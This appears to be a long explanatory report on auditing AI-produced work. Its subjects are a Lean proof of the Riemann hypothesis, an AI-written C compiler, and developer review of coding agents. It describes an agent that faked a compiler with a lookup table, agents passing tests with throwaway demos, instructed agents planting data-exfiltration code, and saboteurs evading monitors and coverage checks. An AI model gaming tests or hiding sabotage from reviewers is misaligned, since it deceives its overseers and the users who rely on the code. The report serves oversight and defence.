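The auditors had very little to read, because Mathlib already contained a definition of the hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll had described it 16 months earlier in a journal article, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Under this definition, the hypothesis is that for every complex number s, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2.

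This is a claim about all zeros, so an unjustified extra condition would make it too weak. Two conditions need checking. The first excludes the negative even numbers, the "trivial zeros", which mathematicians have always excluded. The Lean code writes them as −2(n + 1), which correctly starts at −2 because Lean counts 0 as a natural number. The second condition excludes s = 1, where the true zeta function is infinite. Mathlib assigns an artificial value there because a function in Lean must have a value everywhere.

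A reader also has to trust that Mathlib defines the zeta function correctly. Loeffler and Stoll's project offers some evidence, because it formalized the closely related Dirichlet L-functions and proved Dirichlet's theorem, which implies, for example, that infinitely many primes end in 7. A mistake in the definitions would probably have blocked that proof. The definition of the zeta function also predates the Riemann proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the Riemann proof easier.

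Alpöge's code proves four more theorems, including the analogous hypothesis for all Dirichlet L-functions. Maier notes that mathematicians often use the name "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for broader families of functions, which these theorems don't cover.

### What machines checked

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs the checks as they finished. Times below are in UTC on November 20.

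All 175,187 modules had compiled without an error by 16:43. This showed that the archive was complete and that Lean could process it, but code containing a "sorry" also compiles. Sutherland therefore listed the axioms the five theorems depend on and found only Lean's three standard ones. All the loaded code, used or unused, contained 15 axioms, all from Lean's core.

An author could still cheat by supplying an altered copy of Mathlib. If that copy defined the zeta function as the constant 1, the function would have no zeros, so the hypothesis would be trivially true even though its statement looked the same. Sutherland compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files, and 378 files from libraries that Mathlib depends on, with the official versions, and they matched byte for byte.

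Lean code can also contain programs that run during compilation, in the same process as the kernel. According to a release note from Lean (2026), a malicious program of this kind can use crude methods to get a bad proof accepted. Sutherland therefore used a separate tool, leanchecker, to recheck every compiled module with Lean's kernel. It finished at about 18:17 with no rejections. Volunteers later repeated the whole build in a sandbox with no access to the network or the rest of the machine, and got the same proof.

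Sutherland used Lean 4.33.1, and a flaw in that version illustrates why it is worth rechecking a proof outside the original build. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof with Lean's tick marks beside it in that version. The flaw is in a function that cuts up strings of text, not in the kernel.

For most of the remaining checks, Sutherland used an export of the proof, a 61.6-gigabyte file that lists every definition and proof step as plain data. The file contains no programs, so it can't interfere with the checker that reads it. An auditor also doesn't have to trust whoever or whatever produced the file, because if a sound checker accepts it and it ends in the right theorem, it contains a proof.

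To check that the proof was of the right theorem, the community wrote a "challenge" file that imports only Mathlib and states the five theorems, with "sorry" in place of each proof. Two tools, comparator and con-leche, then compared these statements, including the definitions underneath them, with the ones in Alpöge's library. This would catch a theorem that used a familiar name for a redefined concept. The con-leche comparison accepted 51,692 declarations from the challenge file and matched all five theorems at 21:19. Sutherland's copy of the challenge file also had the same hash as the copy from another volunteer's automated build.

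The last group of checks guards against bugs in Lean's own kernel. Each program in the table is a separate kernel.

| Checker | How it differs from Lean's kernel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| nanoda | Chris Bailey wrote it independently in the language Rust | Accepted the export at 19:05, after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| con-leche | It has a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof | Accepted the export at 21:19, after 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
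| lean4lean | Mario Carneiro wrote it separately, but part of it is a port of Lean's kernel | Accepted every compiled module by about 21:55 |
| con-ron | It also has a formal proof of soundness | Accepted the export by the morning of November 22 |

### Runs that ended without a verdict

In five modules, lean4lean reached its default limit on the number of steps and stopped without rejecting the proof. Each module contained a long calculation passed directly to the kernel. Sutherland raised the limit, and lean4lean accepted all five.

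The copies of con-leche and con-ron bundled with Lean 4.36 couldn't check the proof because they didn't support one unusual data type in it. A newer version of con-leche did support it. The bundled copy of lean4lean couldn't read the core library of the older Lean version in which Alpöge's proof was written.

Honest proofs of this size will run into such limits. An auditor still has to follow them up, because a saboteur could hide a false step in a calculation that a checker is likely to abandon.

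The slowest runs were unfinished when the Lean and Mathlib communities issued their certificate. Lean's default kernel and a variant called the "paranoid" kernel use only one thread each, so they need many hours to check the full export. According to Maier, neither had finished by the morning of November 22, and comparator's own kernel stage was also still running. Yet the communities list Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. Perhaps someone else's run had finished, or the communities were counting the replay of the modules. The discrepancy makes little difference to the result, since the official kernel had already accepted every module.

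Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so Claude helped both to write the proof and to audit it. The verdicts came from the checkers, and anyone with the hardware can repeat them. Claude's double role would be a serious weakness if the verdicts were its opinion. By the time of the certificate, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export. Sutherland estimates that a fresh check with con-leche needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and takes under four minutes on 64 threads.

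### A second audit and a shorter proof

Michael Rubinstein repeated the main checks at the University of Waterloo, starting from Alpöge's original archive. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that compilation, the axiom listing, the replay through Lean's kernel and a nanoda run covering 1,484,729 declarations all finished without errors by November 21. Rubinstein, who also used Claude Code, scanned all the source files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption.

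A far shorter Lean version followed on November 25. Rubinstein credits it to Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines in 794 modules, less than half a percent of the original's length, and a "readable" edition has 300,000 lines.

The theorem statements in the compact edition were identical to the old ones, so nobody had to read anything new to know what the shorter proof establishes. A referee would have to start again if an author cut 99.5% of a paper. Rubinstein ran comparator in its strictest mode on the compact edition. In five hours, it matched the five statements and checked the proof with six kernels (Lean's default and paranoid kernels and the four in the table), all of which accepted it. This run had no sandbox because Rubinstein's cluster doesn't allow comparator's, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result.

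The kernel has therefore checked every part of the compact edition, whereas it had not finished checking the original by the morning of November 22. A person reading one line per second could also get through the compact edition in 21 hours, although nobody could follow the mathematics at that speed.

### Who checks the checker

Two bugs that Lean's developers fixed in July 2026 show why it is reasonable to check a proof with several kernels. Patrick Hulin found the first, a kernel bug fixed on July 22, with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, a malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel, so auditors who used comparator were safe. The second, fixed six days later, was behind Ramana Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. It was worse because it could be exploited even when auditors used comparator.

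skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the explanation by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator. The bug involved inductive types, which are data types built up by rules. A list, for example, is either empty or an item followed by another list. Such types can take parameters, so that a list of numbers differs from a list of words. When one type appeared nested inside another, the kernel built a simplified helper type. Any parameter that the type's contents never mentioned dropped out of the helper, and the kernel then failed to check it. A proof could put an invalid expression there and derive a contradiction.

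Lean's front end, which normally prepares code for the kernel, would have caught the invalid expression. The exploit worked only because it sent the definition directly to the kernel. Maier mentions that some of Alpöge's code also skips the usual front-end checks and leaves the kernel as the only safeguard. Skipping them is legitimate and often faster, but it makes the kernel's correctness more important.

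The independent checkers were less independent than their users had hoped. nanoda did check the neglected parameter, but an older version had a different bug, and Kumar's proof used an expression that triggered both bugs. lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its code for inductive types is a port of Lean's. Kumar believes that the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Jeremy Chen's public report of the nanoda bug. A saboteur could read such reports and exploit the bugs against an auditor whose checker was a week out of date. The Lean Language Reference advises anyone guarding against malicious proofs to update nanoda along with Lean. Sutherland used a version from the 4.33 series, which includes the fixes for both July bugs, according to Lean's release notes.

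Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer who reviewed the July fix, wanted a proof that a checker is sound. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that AI models had become very good at finding kernel bugs, and some people worried that an AI agent would exploit one when it couldn't find a real proof. Breitner has not yet seen an agent attempt this without an explicit request. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection, now has 36 checkers, but a soundness proof would rule out such bugs in the checker it covers. It would also settle doubts about Lean's logic itself, which adding checkers can't do because even bug-free ones all use the same logic.

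Carneiro had been working for years on such a proof for lean4lean, but the theory behind it was unfinished. On July 30, Breitner began a different approach with Claude's help. The prototype treated every Lean expression as the name of a set. It had to prove that an expression still named the same set after being simplified, and that whenever it assigned an expression to a type, the expression's set was a member of the type's set. Under this interpretation, a proof of a statement is a member of the statement's set, and a false statement's set is empty, so a false statement can't have a proof.

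The prototype handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it rebuilt these justifications on every run and was too slow for practical use, and Breitner abandoned it. Its successor, con-leche, is a verified checker, meaning that one proof about the program covers everything it will ever accept. It can therefore be both the fastest and the most trustworthy checker in the table.

The guarantee assumes that ordinary set theory is free of contradictions, but if it weren't, most of modern mathematics would also be in doubt. Someone also has to check the proof of con-leche's soundness, using a computer that could malfunction. For the Riemann certificate to be wrong, that check would have to fail, and nanoda and Lean's kernel would both need errors that let the same 17-million-line proof through.

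### Three objections to machine-checked proofs

In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to accept a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing and reusing its proof. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton apply this argument to OpenAI's 722 papers and raise three objections to machine-checked proofs, which they call specification, regress and utility.

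The specification objection is that a flawless proof is worthless if the definitions are wrong. DeMillo and Lipton's example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces: the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. For a cube this gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cubical hole sealed inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. Euler had a proof but no definition that excluded such cases, and mathematicians took another hundred years to settle on one. They expect the formal statement of any serious open problem to be a large and delicate piece of software that an AI model can easily get wrong.

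That is a problem for statements that need thousands of lines of new definitions, but not for the Riemann hypothesis. Its statement is a single sentence, number theorists had agreed on its meaning for over a century, and experts had put it into Mathlib before the proof existed. The Riemann hypothesis is also a clear counterexample to DeMillo and Lipton's prediction that the definitions for truly interesting theorems will never settle, so that formal provers "will always report *FAILED*".

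DeMillo returned to the subject on November 23 in Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a blog post that contrasts the instant certificate with the months experts spent on a human-written proof of the same hypothesis. The post mentions critics who found vacuous definitions in the middle of Alpöge's code. Lemmas about objects that don't exist are true but empty, which may mislead someone reusing them. They can't make the final theorem false or weaker, because that theorem uses only Mathlib's definitions, and the kernel would reject any step that needed one of the missing objects.

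The regress objection is that machine checking only moves the need for trust into software. DeMillo and Lipton write that a mathematician would have to trust the language model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the compiler and the people who wrote the kernel. They cite a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who showed that inspecting a program's source code is not enough if the tools that process it are corrupt.

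The first two items don't apply here, because the kernel checks each step however Claude arrived at it, and nobody had to translate the statement from a paper. The others still apply, but volunteers ran several checkers, written in different programming languages, on different machines. By de Moura's account, nanoda and Lean's kernel had unrelated bugs, which contradicts DeMillo and Lipton's claim that nanoda failed in July because of blind spots it shared with the kernel. Their point about shared blind spots does apply to lean4lean, which had inherited Lean's bug. It is also a good argument for using a checker with a soundness proof, which they don't discuss.

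They also warn of a "Single Point of Collapse", because one false result in a shared library would let anyone prove anything. Although Alpöge's code depends on Mathlib, the reverse isn't true, so an undetected flaw in Alpöge's code would spread only to results that build on it directly.

The utility objection is harder to answer. DeMillo and Lipton argue that a proof nobody can read conveys a single bit of information, verified or not, and that mathematicians value proofs for the ideas they can take from them. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and define a proof as something that people can share and understand and that gives them insight, a definition that excludes Alpöge's code.

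The single bit is more useful than this suggests when the statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Maier notes that thousands of published results assume it. DeMillo and Lipton had already objected that nobody goes through the literature deleting the word "if", and that the conditional results were valid anyway. But someone who needs the conclusion of such a result can now rely on it. For example, Robin's inequality, which limits how large the sum of a number's divisors can be (for 12, the sum is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28), is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Volunteers combined an existing Lean proof of that equivalence with Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis to prove the inequality without assuming the hypothesis. The combined proof passed a full comparator run.

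### The argument still to be understood

The audit didn't help anyone understand why the hypothesis is true. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced on November 20 by how far people had digested them. He put the Riemann proof last because it existed only in Lean. Since the proof has no paper, it can't have the mismatch between paper and code that Bastounis and colleagues found in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

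Mathematicians began to fill the gap within hours. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide linked to the Lean code, divides the argument into 14 components and outlines it. It starts from the bound that, on certain long ranges, a weighted sum over the primes can't rise much above its expected value. A zero of the zeta function with real part greater than 1/2 would contradict that bound, so there is none. The function's symmetry also pairs each nontrivial zero s with another at 1 − s. A nontrivial zero with real part below 1/2 would therefore have a partner with real part above 1/2, which is impossible, so all the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2.

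For the guide, a kernel checked the later steps separately, with the bound as an explicit assumption. Proving the bound is almost all of the difficulty and draws on several advanced areas of number theory. For the proof of the bound, the guide points readers to the relevant lines of code and checks only some of the steps one by one. The guide maps 107 declarations in total.

Rubinstein is writing a fuller account in the style of ordinary number theory, with help from Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. The first version, on November 21, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. The draft derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two estimates. It proves the estimates from published theorems and reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical language. The kernels have accepted Lean proofs of everything the theorem needs, but the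 draft does not yet prove any of the thirteen hypotheses outright. Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the whole proof.

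## A C compiler written by AI agents and tested against a trusted one

Most software has no formal statement that a proof assistant could check it against, but an auditor can sometimes compare it with a trusted implementation. This works well for compilers, which translate source code into instructions a processor can run.

In February 2026, Anthropic released a compiler for the programming language C that 16 copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 had written in two weeks. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the compiler is 100,000 lines long and cost just under $20,000. Carlini outlined the design, then let the agents work without supervision or internet access. Most of Carlini's effort went into the tests, because an agent that works toward a faulty test will solve the wrong problem.

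Claude's C Compiler (CCC) passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini tried, including the torture suite of GCC, a compiler that programmers have relied on since 1987. CCC could also compile the SQLite database, the game Doom and a version of the Linux operating system that started up on three processor families. But it used GCC for one early step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it compiled ran more slowly than those GCC compiled with all of GCC's optimization switched off. Carlini warned that passing tests can make an unsupervised project look finished when it usually isn't.

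### Finding one bad file among thousands

A test suite contains hundreds of programs, so each agent could work on a different failure. To save time, an agent could run a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent's sample stayed the same between runs, so the agent could tell when its own change had broken something. Different agents had different samples, and sixteen independent 10% samples together cover about 81% of the tests.

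Linux was harder because it is a single program made of thousands of files. If CCC compiled all of them and the result didn't start, the agents couldn't tell which file had caused the failure. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini solved this by compiling most of the files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with CCC. If Linux then worked, the fault wasn't in the files CCC had compiled. If it failed, an agent could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again.

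Suppose a program has eight files and CCC mistranslates file 6. The agent first gives CCC files 1 to 4, and the program works, so the mistranslated file is one of files 5 to 8. Next it gives CCC files 5 and 6, and the program fails. Finally it gives CCC only file 5, and the program works, so the mistranslated file is file 6. Each build halves the number of files left to check. One test of CCC used a version of Linux with 2,844 C files, and 12 builds are enough to find a single mistranslated file in a program of that size.

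The random choice also spreads the agents across different files. If CCC mistranslates 50 (an invented figure) of the 2,844 files and each agent gives CCC a random 2% of them to compile, an agent has about a 64% chance of getting at least one file that CCC mistranslates, and two agents will rarely get the same one.

Simple halving doesn't work when two files fail only together. For example, CCC's version of each file might use more memory than GCC's, so that the program can run with either one but not both. Carlini found such pairs using delta debugging, a family of methods for narrowing down the cause of a failure. The table shows a possible search where files 2 and 7 fail only together.

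| Build | Files given to CCC | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 | Works | |
| 2 | 5–8 | Works | The failure needs a file from each half |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 5–8 | Fails | One culprit is file 1 or 2 |
| 4 | 1 and 5–8 | Works | It is file 2 |
| 5 | 2, 5 and 6 | Works | The other is file 7 or 8 |
| 6 | 2 and 7 | Fails | It is file 7 |

To find two files that fail only when CCC compiles both, a search can keep one half of the files compiled with CCC while it narrows down the other half. Small random samples usually miss such pairs. A 2% sample includes both files only about once in 2,500 draws, so CCC could pass thousands of mixed builds and still fail when it compiles everything.

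### What random programs exposed

People wrote the programs in CCC's test suites, but software can also generate test programs at random. Csmith and YARPGen are two such generators from computer scientist John Regehr's research group. YARPGen computes what each of its programs should print, so it doesn't need a second compiler. Csmith can't do this, so its users compile each program with two compilers, or with two settings of the same one, and compare the outputs.

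Regehr (2026) cites an early trial in which CCC silently mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. At the Csmith rate, about 20 random programs would have a 95% chance of exposing a fault. Typical programs are much less likely to expose one. *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* (2026) compared CCC and GCC on short hand-written programs, and their outputs matched on memory layout, function pointers and floating-point arithmetic.

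Most of the bugs that Regehr found involved confusion between signed and unsigned numbers or between 32-bit and 64-bit ones. In C, a 32-bit unsigned whole number can be as large as 4,294,967,295, but a signed one, which can also be negative, can only go up to 2,147,483,647. CCC mistranslated a program that divides 3,357,492,005 by 3 because it used a shortcut for division that is valid only for numbers within the signed range.

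Regehr used a tool that keeps deleting parts of a failing program as long as the program still fails, which usually leaves only a few lines. Regehr then gave each short program to OpenAI's coding agent Codex and asked it to repair CCC. After 11 repairs, Regehr found no further mistranslations in tests with about 200,000 new YARPGen programs and about 200,000 Csmith programs. By the rule of three, the failure rate for each kind of program is probably below 1 in 67,000.

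That rate applies only to the kinds of program these tools write. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) explain that a generator stops finding bugs because its biases keep it from exercising parts of the compiler, even if bugs remain there. Csmith had apparently stopped finding bugs in GCC and another leading compiler, LLVM, when other methods found many more. Regehr has no doubt that CCC still contains bugs that neither generator can find.

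A difference in output isn't always a bug. One of Regehr's shortened programs did something for which C defines no correct result, so two correct compilers could produce different outputs for it. Codex went badly wrong trying to "repair" CCC for that program, and Regehr discarded the change.

### Faults that the supplied tests could not show

The torture suite contains only valid programs, but a C compiler must also reject invalid ones. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, ran CCC on their own tests and found that it accepts programs that declare the same variable twice or pass three values to a function that takes two. (They give its length as 186,000 lines, so they may have tested a later version.)

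CCC passed 97.8% of 46 tests of single language features but only 83.3% of 299 further tests. It passed over 97% of the tests on valid programs that combine several features, so its failure to reject invalid programs explains most of the gap. The 83.3% is also inflated, because 150 of the 299 tests came from the torture suite, which the agents had used during development. If CCC passed all 150, it passed only about 66% of the other 149.

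A compiler developer who spent a few hours reading the code reached the same conclusion. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) calls the missing checks CCC's major blind spot and suggests that Claude's training data is partly responsible, since published code rarely contains errors that a compiler must reject. The post also points to a free collection of tests for such errors. An auditor without that collection could break valid programs on purpose and check whether the compiler rejects them.

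Comparing outputs also does not test speed. *CCC vs GCC* (2026) reports that SQLite gave correct results when compiled with CCC but took 2 hours and 6 minutes to run 42 operations, compared with 10.3 seconds when compiled with GCC without optimization. A single query took 7,432 seconds with CCC and 0.047 seconds with GCC. The post attributes this to inefficient use of memory, repeated over about a billion steps. But no ordinary processor could run a billion such steps in 0.047 seconds, so GCC's version probably took a shortcut that CCC's version did not. CCC may therefore have mistranslated something that affects only the speed.

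Some of CCC's code for making programs faster has no effect. Shape of Code found that compiled programs still calculated the same expression twice, even though CCC contains code meant to prevent this. In the *CCC vs GCC* tests, CCC produced the same file, byte for byte, when asked for more optimization.

Other faults appeared only on other people's machines. Within hours of the release, a user reported that CCC couldn't compile the simple example in its own instructions on fresh installations of two popular versions of Linux, because it looked for some standard files in the wrong folders. *CCC vs GCC* also reports a failed attempt to build a working Linux. CCC compiled all 2,844 C files without an error, but the linker, which joins compiled files into one program, produced 40,784 errors. Carlini had said that CCC's own linker and assembler (the tool that produces the final machine code) were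 still buggy, and had used GCC's for the demonstration video, which may explain why the results disagree.

### Code that only fits its tests

A more serious worry is that an AI author has written code that passes the tests and does little else. Chris Lattner, who built the C compiler Clang, read CCC's code and saw signs of this. The most worrying example in *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) is that CCC doesn't seem to read the standard files that describe a system's built-in functions. Lattner thinks the items its tests need are written directly into its code, and concludes that CCC won't work well far beyond those tests.

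Regehr's experiment gives a more favorable picture. Eleven repairs were enough to make CCC work on new programs within the part of C that the two generators use. If CCC had been too specialized, no reasonable number would have been enough. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) applies the same reasoning to Axon, another compiler, which a coding agent developed using a small set of benchmark programs. At first, most random inputs exposed a defect or made Axon's built-in checker reject an optimization, but after a small number of repairs, new random inputs exposed no more problems. If the code had merely fitted the benchmarks, each repair would have helped with little beyond the input that prompted it.

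Zhao and colleagues found a much clearer case when they asked AI agents to write a C compiler and gave them some of the tests. An agent ran the visible test programs through GCC, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers there. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests, so it chose the table.

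Deliberate tricks like this were rare across the 30 programming tasks in the study. More often, the agents built features that worked separately but not together. One AI-written database passed every visible test, each covering a single feature, but only 35% of the hidden tests, which combined features. Zhao and colleagues count any gap between visible and hidden test scores as "reward hacking", meaning that the agent gets a good score without doing what the user wanted. This stretches the term, since an honest programmer could also fail to make the features work together.

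Hidden tests stop being useful once the agents can see them. Giving agents harder visible tests narrowed the gap from 35 to 9 percentage points on the database task but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task.

Agents may get a perfect test score without using the code they were asked to write. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents that could run the tests while building a software library sometimes passed them with a throwaway demo and left the library unused or missing. An auditor can detect this without reading the code by disabling the library and checking whether the tests still pass.

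An auditor who compares a new program with a trusted one should run the new program on a machine where the trusted one isn't installed. Otherwise the new program could pass by having the trusted one do the work, as CCC openly does with GCC for code needed to start Linux on a PC.

### When there is nothing to compare with

A trusted reference usually exists when AI rewrites old software. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) describes a benchmark in which AI models recreate whole existing programs without seeing their source code, so the new program's output can be checked against the original's. For a new program with no original, an auditor could have a second AI model write another version from the same description, but two models that learned from similar code may make the same mistakes.

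The auditor can instead test properties that must hold whatever the right answer is. For example, compressing a file and then decompressing it must give back the original. Software can check this on millions of random files without knowing what any compressed file should look like. As with formal statements, the property may be too weak. A compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged would pass, so the auditor should also check that typical files get smaller.

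AI agents often choose weak properties to test. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, Luu asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to write software for the compression format Zstd, using 26 different prompts, most of which named a testing or proof technique. Luu then ran hidden tests on the software, averaging 80 runs for each prompt and effort setting. No technique did far better than the others, and the prompt with no extra instructions did well above average.

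The agents mostly used the techniques superficially. One part of Zstd handles four streams of data at once, and some agents tested it with four identical streams. A program that swapped two of the streams would pass that test. Someone could notice this flaw by reading only the tests, which are usually much shorter than the program.

Axon's basic translation steps have computer-checked proofs, but these depend on a mathematical model of the processor's instructions being accurate. Nobody can prove the model is accurate without a formal description of the hardware, so Rinard's system still has to test it against a real processor. The system generates random sequences of 6 to 32 instructions, runs each sequence in the model and on the processor, and compares the results.

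### Faults that almost no input triggers

All these methods need an input that exposes the fault. Accidental errors often occur at the limits of what a program can handle, as with the division that went wrong for numbers above the signed range. In Rinard's tests, two-thirds of the constants come from a list of values likely to cause errors, such as the largest and smallest possible numbers and numbers next to powers of two.

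A saboteur would choose an unremarkable number instead. Suppose a program misbehaves only on one particular 64-bit value. At 100 million random tests a night, the rate Amazon uses for Cedar, finding that value would take about 500 million years on average. A sabotaged compiler could also translate every test program correctly but add a backdoor when it compiles a particular login program.

An auditor can record which lines of code run during the tests and then read the lines that never ran. This would expose a backdoor in its own block of code that runs only when the secret value appears. But a saboteur who expects this check could build the trigger into a calculation that runs every time, so every line would appear to have been tested.

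## Developers reviewing code from an AI agent

Tests can only expose behavior they trigger, so most teams also ask a developer to approve an AI agent's code before it is merged. In 2026, researchers at Northeastern University measured how well developers detect sabotage by the agent during this review. The newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership describes the experiment in *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?*

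The 107 participants each spent five hours building an online shop in Python with one of four leading coding agents. The work had five parts, and the code for each had to pass automated tests. The researchers had secretly told the agents to add code that would send made-up personal data to an outside server. In 19 sessions, a checker model monitored the agent and showed the developer security warnings.

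| Sessions | Number | Developer accepted the malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| No checker model | 88 | 83 (94%) |
| Checker model gave a correct warning | 16 | 9 (56%) |
| Checker model missed the sabotage | 3 | 3 |

About 70% of the developers had more than three years of coding experience, and 86% reported a background related to security. Without a checker model, the three most capable agents got their malicious code accepted in 94% to 100% of sessions. The fourth succeeded in only 82%, because some of its messages to the developer revealed what it was doing.

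The experiment doesn't show how often agents sabotage code of their own accord, because the researchers asked for the sabotage. Two of the four models refused when asked explicitly. People may also read more carefully when they are responsible for a real product than they did in this exercise. But someone who has worked with an agent for months without trouble may read less carefully than these participants did.

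### Why developers missed the code

Participants mostly judged the agent by whether its code passed the tests. On a five-point scale, their average trust in coding agents rose from 3.52 before the session to 3.71 after it, and fell to 2.98 when the researchers told them about the sabotage. Passing the tests was reasonable evidence that the shop worked, but not that the code did nothing else.

The 11 developers who caught the sabotage started with less trust than the 94 who missed it, averaging 3.18 compared with 3.56. The comparison leaves out two participants. Wariness may have made the 11 look harder, but the group is too small to rule out other differences.

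Some developers asked the agent about suspicious code, then accepted an innocent explanation. A saboteur will usually have one ready, so it would be better to check the code against something the agent didn't write, such as the team's list of services the shop is supposed to contact.

Habit played a part too. One participant said, "I'm always used to clicking approve directly." *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found similar habits in a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Sixty-nine percent agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with AI-written code, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

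About half of the developers said they carefully review most or all of the code. Yet 61% of them often approved at least one kind of agent action, such as running a destructive command or reading a file of passwords, without looking closely. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Such an action may leave no trace in the finished code, so an auditor who reads every line could still miss it. The auditor would need a log of the agent's actions, but only 20% of the developers reported logging or auditing them.

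Telling reviewers that an AI wrote the code may not make them more thorough. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but the researchers labeled some passages as AI-generated. Participants looked at a passage for up to 60% longer when it had the label. Closer reading usually involves shorter eye jumps, but the jumps stayed about the same length. The files contained planted flaws, but the researchers did not measure how many of them the participants found.

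Reviewers also need to recognize a flaw when they see it. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, a study of 15 software engineers, the engineers shifted their thinking about security from writing code to reviewing it, which leaves more flaws to catch in review. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) suggests that this is risky. In its experiment, 44 professional developers completed security tasks with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. None produced a fully secure program, even though they knew that the researchers would evaluate security, and many didn't realize that their program was insecure.

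### Warnings that developers did not act on

The checker model's warnings helped. Among developers who received a correct warning, 44% kept the malicious code out, compared with 6% of those who had no checker model. But a more accurate checker would have added little. If it had flagged the sabotage in all 19 sessions and developers had responded at the same rate, about 8 would have kept the code out instead of 7. If developers had acted on every warning they actually received, 16 would have. The share of warned developers who let the code in, 56%, is imprecise because it comes from 16 sessions (95% confidence interval about 30% to 80%), but anywhere in that range, acting on the warnings would have made a bigger difference than improving the checker's accuracy.

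In six of the nine failures, the developer had done very little code review. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership concludes that seniority offered no protection, since 67% of the nine had more than three years of experience, about the same as in the whole study. But only 44% had a security background, compared with 86% of all participants. If the two figures use the same definition, security knowledge may have helped people take the warnings seriously. The newsletter doesn't give the wording of the warnings or the amount of code developers had to review, and either could have affected how they responded.

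Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much larger experiment on a simpler decision. Claude Code can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. In sessions with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one of these requests with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, but the drop is what one would expect if people stop reading requests that are nearly always harmless.

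An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making that check the default. The testers had none of their own projects at risk, and the comparison leaves out how often the check blocks safe commands.

People sometimes approve a bad action even when asked about it directly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, some of which overstepped its authority. Participants who decided on each action approved 40% of the overreaching ones. Participants in another group first wrote rules for which actions the agent could take without asking, then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The two groups judged different mixes of actions, so writing the rules may not have caused the difference.

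Every agent in the Northeastern experiment was a saboteur. At work, where sabotage is presumably rarer, most warnings would probably be false. Suppose that one session in 1,000 involves sabotage and that the checker model wrongly warns about 5% of honest sessions (both figures are invented). Even if it catches 84% of sabotage, as in the experiment, only about one warning in 60 would be correct. After investigating 50 false alarms, a developer would have a fairly good reason to skip the next warning.

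In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they respond to agents' requests for permission. How closely people examined a request depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the time pressure and the possible consequences. The researchers advise that software should not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired.

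Adding AI-written review comments won't necessarily help either. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers given such comments found more minor problems than without them, but no more serious ones, and saved no time.

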